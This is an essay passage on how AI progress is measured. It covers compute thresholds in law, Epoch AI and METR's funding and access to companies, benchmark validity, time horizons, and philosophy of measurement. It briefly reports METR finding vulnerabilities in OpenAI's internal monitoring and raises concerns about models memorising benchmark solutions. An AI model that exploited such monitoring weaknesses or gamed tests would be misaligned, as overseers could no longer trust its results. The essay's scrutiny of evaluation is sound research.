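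Much of the public saw only the final ratio. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said in its summary that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the ratio applied only to well-specified tasks.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute, which a developer can calculate before anyone tests the finished model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 set different thresholds and count compute differently.

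| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| What counts | pretraining, making synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before release | the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer |
| Legal effect | the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so its provider must test it and reduce the risks | the model is a "frontier model", and its developer has duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents |

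Some of California's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In Europe, a provider can try to show that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk.

Neither law mentions Epoch AI or makes a duty depend on its estimates. The developer has to count its own operations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe the same two main methods of calculating compute as Epoch AI's documentation, but these are standard formulas, so the resemblance doesn't show that the Commission took them from Epoch AI.

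Epoch AI's estimates were more useful to people trying to understand what a threshold would cover. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵, supports this. But Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative, with a 90% range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, so the outside evidence was too uncertain to establish whether GPT-4 was above the threshold.

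Relying on Epoch AI's conventions can also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a particular model is above a legal threshold. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, while both laws include it. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the main column of Epoch AI's database would put the model below California's threshold, but the legal total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it. An error in the hardware estimate can make a model seem to be above a threshold when it is below. Vladimir Nesov's revised assumptions would cut the guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds, to about 7.5 × 10²⁵, which is above only the European one.

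Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that count includes reinforcement learning, those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are. Anthropic can still have duties under the law because of its larger models.

The thresholds stay fixed while the trends that Epoch AI measures continue. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months, so a law aimed at a few exceptional models soon covers many. Better algorithms can let equally capable models fall below the thresholds, because they need less computation to train. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations two years later with about 3 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

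Both laws allow for this problem. The Commission can change the European threshold, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. To do this, officials will need to know how fast compute and algorithms are improving, and Epoch AI publishes the main public series on both. Recent proposals to pace AI development by pretraining loss or by an index of ability would give measurement organizations a larger role, because developers can't calculate either figure until someone chooses the text for measuring loss or the benchmarks for the index.

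## Who controls what the measuring organizations can see and publish?

Epoch AI and METR depend on donors for money and on AI companies for access to unreleased models and internal data. The companies need them too, because people are more likely to believe an outside measurement than a company's own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's time-horizon result for Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of progress, but says that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, an interpretation METR warns against.

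### Donors and clients

Epoch AI relies mainly on donations. According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, which brought the grantmaker's total since March 2025 to $34.6 million. Some of the smaller grants paid for specific projects, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers. By funding specific projects, a donor can influence which trends Epoch AI measures without interfering with any result.

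Epoch AI also works for clients and with AI companies. Its *Work with our experts* offers research reports, model evaluations and new benchmarks. An older version of its *Our Funding* lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as collaborators, and its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* says the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index came from joint work with Google DeepMind researchers. Google's staff therefore helped design an index that ranks Google's models. Google has gained no obvious advantage from this, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's models shared the top score in November 2026, and anyone can inspect the formula.

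METR has stricter rules, taking no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a collaborative funding initiative, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

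AI companies give METR a significant number of free tokens. If a company stopped, METR could pay to test that company's public models, but it couldn't buy access to the unreleased ones. Companies therefore have more influence over METR through access to unreleased models than through the monetary value of the tokens.

Donors could also be a source of bias. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and people who fear such mistakes may be more willing to fund evidence of rapid progress than evidence of a slowdown. However, at least one of METR's corrections, which fixed a statistical error in March 2026, made growth look slower.

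### The FrontierMath agreement

Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest involved FrontierMath, a math benchmark it announced in November 2024. Epoch AI did not tell the public, or many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, that OpenAI was paying for the problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says the two organizations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and advertised a FrontierMath score of about 25%, when no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper on the benchmark only after that announcement.

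OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. A model that has seen a solution in training may repeat it without being able to solve similar problems, so outsiders interpreting the score had to rely on a promise they couldn't check.

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI promised future contributors clearer information about funding and access to their work. It also said it would withhold the solutions to some problems from OpenAI to check for memorization.

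OpenAI later commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder set of 50 research-level problems. Two are public and 20 form a private holdout set. If a model did much better on the other 28 than on the holdout set, memorization would be a likely explanation. With so few problems, however, this comparison can detect only large effects. Even if the two groups were equally hard, a model that scores around 50% could show a gap of up to about 29 percentage points by chance (the 95% range).

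Branford and Kraft argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The secrecy was a good reason to distrust the December score, which came from OpenAI's own testing. But in April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. The two tests used different versions of the model and different amounts of computing, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Still, Epoch AI was willing to publish a much lower score than the one its client had advertised.

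### Who gets to test what

Companies decide which unreleased models outsiders may test and when. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to METR's announcement as reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

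A company can also admit one evaluator and refuse another. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, though it wants them to have expertise and independence and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

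EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the team equipment and office space. It cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are hard to provide here because researchers without the same access can't check what METR's staff found inside the company.

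METR's access also depends on whether company employees feel free to talk to it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". These accounts don't establish what anyone told METR. The dismissals did not visibly end OpenAI's cooperation with METR. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which had found several new vulnerabilities.

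### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access for the November assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, unreleased models' scores, and forecasts for a future model.

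Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. METR could publish the conclusions freely, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

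METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had much milder redactions. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none affected METR's conclusions. Readers could still follow most of the argument in that evaluation, whereas in November 2026 they had to trust METR's judgment of evidence they couldn't see. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

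Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the limits that could stop progress from accelerating further. Forecasters can use the published ratio to estimate how fast Anthropic has been improving, but they need that analysis to judge how long the pace can last.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival that learned which training methods worked could copy them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the public can't tell whether each one was necessary. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day,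 in a letter with the same title, that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

METR's access has let it correct Anthropic in public. In its review of the February risk report, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and advised readers to use the original. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR received, including results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research and five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report. METR could later show that Anthropic was less certain in its private August report than in the public one, a difference that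 Brinsa considers more important than the speed-up itself. Anthropic gave METR deeper access in August despite METR's criticism in May, which is some evidence that METR can be critical and still get access.

### When companies measure themselves

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can show what models can do, but that measuring how much they speed up AI development requires evidence from inside companies. This is a fair point, because a model's test scores don't show how much other models contributed to building it. Anthropic (2026) set out plans in May for The Anthropic Institute, its research group on AI's effects, to study AI-driven research using information from inside the company and publish what it learns. In September, Anthropic published its own metrics on how much research is led by AI, how people oversee that work, and how the company allocates compute.

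Forecasters already extrapolate Anthropic's figures. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's calculation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. But "leading" research has no standard definition. If Anthropic counted a project as AI-led when a person chose the question and Claude did everything else, the figure could reach 100% even though people still made the most important decisions. METR's choice of tasks raises similar problems, but critics can recalculate its published results under other assumptions. To do the same with Anthropic's figure, they would need records of individual projects.

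Outside organizations use some company data in their measurements. METR, for example, used OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. But outsiders can't reproduce the internal benchmark scores behind Anthropic's version, so Epoch AI couldn't replace it if Anthropic stopped sharing it.

Training compute is the clearest case of company statements replacing a series of outside estimates. Where Epoch AI has no estimate, outsiders have to rely on disclosures like Kaplan's. Anthropic chose when to publish that disclosure and how precise to make it.

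### Power over the tests

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why only a few organizations may be able to make good tests of the best models. In their model,

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

A benchmark's validity depends on how many of its tasks are near the limit of what the best models can do. Saturated tasks and tasks that every model fails add little, and tasks that developers have seen or trained for count less. Halving the validity doubles the random error. Bias is separate from random error, so better tasks in the same style won't necessarily remove it.

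As models improve, the makers of a benchmark have to replace its easy tasks with harder ones, which only scarce and expensive experts can write. The makers also collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a new task costs $16,000 to make and is worth $50,000 to everyone who relies on the results. A business that can earn only a fifth of that value, or $10,000, won't make it. Donations let METR and Epoch AI build such tasks anyway, but few organizations have donors on that scale. Esposito and Zhang conclude that control over benchmarks brings power over how AI progress is described. Their equations explain why good tests are scarce but don't establish that scarcity brings power. METR's position does support that claim, since no one else has a comparably long series of time horizons.

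Branford and Kraft add that benchmarks influence the technology as well as its reputation. Developers who beat the best existing score win praise, downloads and trust, so they build systems that will do well on prominent tests. Branford and Kraft also describe how a flawed test can become a standard, as with RealToxicityPrompts. Many developers use it to check for toxic language, although it relies on a scoring service, Perspective, whose owner is about to shut it down. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none. Nearly half gave no argument or evidence for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it does.

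They go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. METR's and Epoch AI's published data have let outsiders find real weaknesses, such as the flat stretch in task difficulty, and METR has published its own corrections. This openness limits both organizations' control over the calculations much more than their control over what to measure. A critic can refit METR's curve in an afternoon, but building a rival set of tasks would require money, experts and access to models.

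Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's tasks makes the test less valid, because developers can train on them, but that publishing the procedures for choosing and scoring the tasks makes it more trustworthy. They recommend secret tasks, open procedures, independent governance and public funding. METR keeps most of its tasks private and explains its methods in detail, but its own staff decide which new tasks to add. Epoch AI publishes its inclusion rules, though its changelog omits at least one change to them.

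These checks work best on the public series and worst on assessments inside companies. Within weeks of METR's November report, critics redrew its graph of Anthropic's index with different sets of models. They could not reanalyze the evidence METR found most informative, because most of it was redacted.

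## Do the trends hold outside the measurers' own tests?

METR's staff chose the tasks behind the time-horizon trend and decided how to score them. Looking at how the same models do on other work is one way to find out how general the trend is.

Suppose models' time horizon in another field is 50 times shorter but doubles just as fast. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling that field stays about two years behind, and a forecaster can correct for this by adding two years. If the horizon in the other field doubles more slowly, the gap keeps widening and no fixed delay will correct the forecast. If long tasks in that field are no harder for AI than short ones, models don't have a meaningful time horizon there.

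### Websites, cars and videos

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers nine benchmarks that had public scores and some indication of how long people take. METR used its usual success curve but allowed for lucky guesses:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

*p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, *q* is the chance given by the usual curve, and *c* is the chance of guessing right when the model can't work out the answer. On a question with four options, *c* is 25%. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to find both the time horizon and the curve's slope, *β*. For those, METR set *β* at 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the score. When METR tested this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%.

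| Kind of work | Best models' time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, math contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful figure | no meaningful figure |

Computer use is the clearest case in which AI's time horizon is shorter than on METR's software tasks but grows at the same rate. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) illustrates the gap with OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores. People succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds. The best AI system in May 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time, when the best models already had a time horizon of about an hour on the software tasks. OSWorld's makers traced 75% of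 the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If that was the main obstacle, better tools could close much of the gap at once, but METR doubted that clicking explained the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure.

Progress was slower in driving, where the horizon of Tesla's software grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or eightfold in five years. A horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold in the same time.

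Video questions can't be compared with METR's tasks by the length of the video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that most of a long video was irrelevant to the question, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks the relevant parts. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points each time the length of the relevant parts doubled, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Price doesn't work as a scale either. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

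Most of these estimates are rough. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how long people take by building a simple app and timing himself on practice questions. For a mock version of the AIME, a math contest for American high school students, he assumed that the hardest question takes five times as long as the easiest. METR also warns that people build benchmarks where answers are easy to check, and perhaps where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States, barely appear in these benchmarks.

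A time horizon measured in one field can be a misleading guide to others. Ho cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu in which the chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but nobody could have used those programs to predict when computers would write software.

In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa predicted that tests closer to economic output would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. The computer-use results fit this prediction, but the driving results don't. Rates of improvement may well have diverged since then. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024, but its measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers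 are harder to check.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Even within programming, automated scoring can give a different result from human review. In August 2025, METR (2025) gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR first scored the model's work using tests that the maintainers had written and the model could not see.

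The model passed 38% of the jobs, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR's usual curve gives a model with a one-hour horizon about a 44% chance of passing a 1.3-hour task. That is within the interval, so by this standard the jobs were no harder than METR's own tasks.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that a maintainer couldn't add any of them to the project without substantial further work. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault, and every solution had at least three. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and the reviewers thought one got even the central function wrong. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for a typical job.

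Four solutions is a small sample. If half of all passing solutions were good enough to use, a sample of four would still contain no usable ones one time in 16. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic scaffold. But the result fits METR's original paper, which scored each task's "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features of real work it had, such as an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks.

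The review shows that the model's time horizon is shorter when people judge the whole product, but not how much shorter, because a horizon can't be measured for a model with no successes. It also can't show how fast the horizon is growing by that standard, since METR reviewed only one model. METR's staff saw the model make partial progress on documentation and testing, and thought such skills could be improving about as fast as models' other skills while lagging behind them. Someone would have to repeat the review with newer models to check that.

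### Programmers with and without AI

METR took those tasks from a larger experiment on whether AI saves programmers time. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

That result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR's later data no longer support it. A second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks with AI took the original developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

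METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

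Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks. AI would cut four of them to half an hour each and not change the other six, saving 30% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of those four out of the experiment, the measured saving falls to 11%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. In February 2026, it concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

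These experiments can't be used to check how fast METR's time horizons are growing. Taken at face value, the results show that the original developers' speed with AI, relative to working without it, rose by a factor of about 1.45 between the two studies. METR's time horizons grew about ninefold from OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to GPT-5.2 a year later. Nobody should expect the two measures to grow at the same rate, because a longer horizon makes no difference to a task the model could already do, and the developer still has to decide what to build and check the result.

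Kwa (2026) reached a much higher figure in July from a different kind of evidence. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If agents write longer code for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

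### Tasks that need judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included work that no program can score, such as designing tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, though how poor a result that is depends on how often they would find a human colleague's first design useful. Newsroom America reported that in another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, called the more creative tests a welcome change and wasn't surprised by the results.

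A single round of failures isn't enough to measure the rate of improvement, but it shows that models that can finish week-long programming tasks still can't do some of the work of METR's own researchers, which is part of AI research. If models are improving more slowly at that work than at programming, a forecast of automated research based on programming tasks will be too early, and adding a fixed delay for the current gap won't be enough to correct it.

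It may also be hard to build any scale for such work. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the goals of real projects change along the way, and that people can disagree afterward about whether the work was good. Employers have the same trouble judging human workers. Timing people on such work is of little use if nobody can agree when they have succeeded.

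### Requests inside OpenAI

AI companies can avoid some of these problems by recording what happens when their own researchers give agents real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, has the most useful figures so far. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

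METR's formula can turn that rise into a rough doubling time. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, that is 1.75 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every four months. This is close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update, but a slope of 0.4 would give 2.7 months and a slope of 0.8 would give 5.3.

The tasks also changed during those months. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), said in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. The success rate understates the agents' improvement if tasks within the two-to-four-hour range became more complex, but overstates it if researchers instead learned which requests tend to work.

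The September report also announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents failed on more than half of much shorter tasks. Both results can be true, because tasks of the same length differ so much that a system can do some three-day tasks and still fail at many three-hour ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, which is work on the software that runs finished models. If both kinds of task took people equally long, METR's formula would give the agents a time horizon about 16 times as long for the checks as for the coding.

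### Naam's ratios

Naam used OpenAI's data, and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Naam compared the task length at which each company's agents succeed at 80% of real requests with the 80% horizon that a matching model should have according to benchmarks, calculated by converting its score on Epoch AI's index into METR's hours. Naam's published ratios imply that the task length for real requests is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which would be a little over six hours in each case if the internal figures were 12 and 9 minutes.

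Other choices for the benchmark side give much larger ratios. Naam's estimate for the best model from any company on September 1 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Using the *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114. Less than two weeks before Naam's essay, Mowshowitz took METR's assessment of Anthropic as a sign that progress was several months ahead of that scenario. Mowshowitz was looking at how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam was looking at how long a task OpenAI's and Google's agents could reliably finish.

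One of the three objections Naam answers is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong comparison. The conversion from index points to hours is rough, but the gap remains without it. According to press reports, METR's November update gave GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of around three hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours. If OpenAI's researchers were using a model about as good as Astra, METR's figure is about 16 times too high for their work.

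Much of that difference could arise because the time a job takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair METR's own software as the engineers who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, two and a half of their hours would be 12 to 45 hours for one of METR's contractors, a range that includes Astra's 40. The results on the open-source jobs count against this explanation. Those maintainers also knew their projects well, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed their tests about as often as METR's curve predicts from the maintainers' own times. If those times were multiplied by 5 to 18, the curve would predict a success rate of 6% to 17%, below the whole interval METR found.

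Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers assign may be impossible. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but a researcher can easily ask for an experiment that was never going to work. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten the horizon measured at 80% success. If one in five requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. With METR's usual slope, a share of 19% would make the measured horizon 33 times too short, which would account for all of Naam's gap for OpenAI. But the agents should then have completed about 72% of the three-hour tasks, and OpenAI reported 46%. Impossible tasks could explain the entire gap only if they were much more common among the longer requests.

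Impossible requests could also explain why Naam finds slower growth. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and concludes that the gap is widening every month. But if the share of impossible requests rose from 5% to 15% as researchers became more ambitious, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by 1.8 doublings, canceling about seven months of progress at four months per doubling. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is less sensitive to such a change, and it kept pace with METR's trend. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that horizons are shorter on real work, but they don't establish that those horizons are growing more slowly. OpenAI would have to rerun the same requests with old and new models to settle that.

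The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the larger ratios, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's agents with a benchmark estimate for a matching model. Naam had little data on Anthropic because the company has not published success rates like OpenAI's, and because METR could not disclose most of the evidence it found most informative in its study of the company. Anthropic could show whether it is that far ahead by publishing how often its agents complete its researchers' requests, broken down by how long the work would take a person.

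## Is convention settling what counts as the same kind?

METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra and the two and a half hours implied by OpenAI's own requests could both be right, because they describe different work. More data would make both figures more precise but wouldn't settle which one to extrapolate. Philosophers, historians and sociologists have studied similar problems in cases involving emeralds, thermometers, industrial censuses and law schools. Almost none of that work concerns AI, so applying it to METR and Epoch AI requires inference.

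### What the data leave open

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a cut-off date, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

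The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough to rule the word out. Suppose "bleen" is the same word with the colors swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman thought "green" was the right word to predict with because people have relied on it in far more past predictions than "grue", which he called entrenchment. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this answer is also inadequate.

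Goodman's standard of entrenchment is awkward for a young field because it depends on how often people have extrapolated a pattern, not on how often they were right. METR published its time horizon measure in March 2025, and within about a year newspapers, companies and forecasters were extrapolating its trend. By that standard, the trend's popularity would count as a reason to extrapolate it again.

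METR's trend line is also somewhat like grue. Its early points are models that METR scored on very short questions, and its later points are agents that work with tools for hours. "Leading model" covers both, much as "grue" covers both green and blue things. METR had a good reason for the switch, since GPT-2 can't do an agent's tasks, and the trend line's definition, unlike grue's, doesn't include a date. Still, a quantity made of different parts can follow a regular pattern for years and then stop following it when the parts change again.

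Probabilities raise the same difficulty, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome differs from group to group. Suppose an OpenAI researcher gives an agent a complex inference-coding job that would take a person three hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours but only 25% of complex inference coding. Jobs that fit both descriptions are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, and if the researcher keeps adding details, the group eventually contains only the job itself. No general rule determines where to stop. A forecaster who wants a growth rate for 2027 must likewise choose whether to group it with every year since 2019 or only with those since 2024.

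### Agreeing first and measuring afterward

Alain Desrosières, a statistician at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, held that to quantify something is first to invent a convention and then to measure. People have to agree that certain things are equivalent before anyone can count them. *The Economics of Convention and Statistics* (Desrosières, 2011) describes research on how French officials had classified industries since the 18th century. They grouped businesses first by raw material, later by production technique and later still by what the product was for. A carriage maker might have been grouped with furniture makers when officials sorted by raw material, since both worked in wood, and with other vehicle makers when they sorted by the product's use. Such a change alone could make an industry's measured output rise or fall.

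In 1976 INSEE held a conference with historians. According to Desrosières, the historians mostly wanted sources and long time series, while the statisticians urged them to study how people had produced those series. Users of AI trends, like the historians, tend to want the longest series available, but a longer series usually contains more changes in the rules used to produce it.

Desrosières also distinguishes classifying by a general criterion from classifying by resemblance to a typical example. INSEE's classification of occupations mixed the two, which irritated theorists who wanted a single principle. Epoch AI's "notable" label is a similar mixture, since a model can qualify by passing 5,000 citations or because the staff judge it comparably important. Using judgment lets the staff include important models that a citation threshold would exclude, but outsiders can't reproduce that judgment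 exactly.

A more serious problem is circularity. Desrosières cites Bénédicte Reynaud's finding that French surveys of pay took their categories from collective agreements between employers and unions. The surveys then "rediscovered" the management models behind those agreements. AI measurement could be circular in the same way. Developers train models on programming partly because a computer can check the answers, and measurers test programming partly for the same reason. The results will then show that AI is improving quickly, without anyone having looked at the work that both groups left out.

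### Thermometers that disagreed

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, gives a more hopeful account of conventions in his book *Inventing Temperature*. Early thermometers used different liquids, with 0 marked at the freezing point of water, 100 at the boiling point and equal divisions in between, and they agreed only at those two points. The readings below come from NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

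| Mercury | Alcohol | Water | Rise in alcohol reading | Rise in water reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 25 | 22 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 | 26 | 31 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 43 |

If something warms steadily according to a mercury thermometer, it warms faster and faster according to a water thermometer. To find out which liquid expands evenly, a physicist would have to compare its volume with the true temperature, but can only learn the temperature from a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, because the measurement relies on a law ("nomos" in Greek) that nobody can test without already having the measurement.

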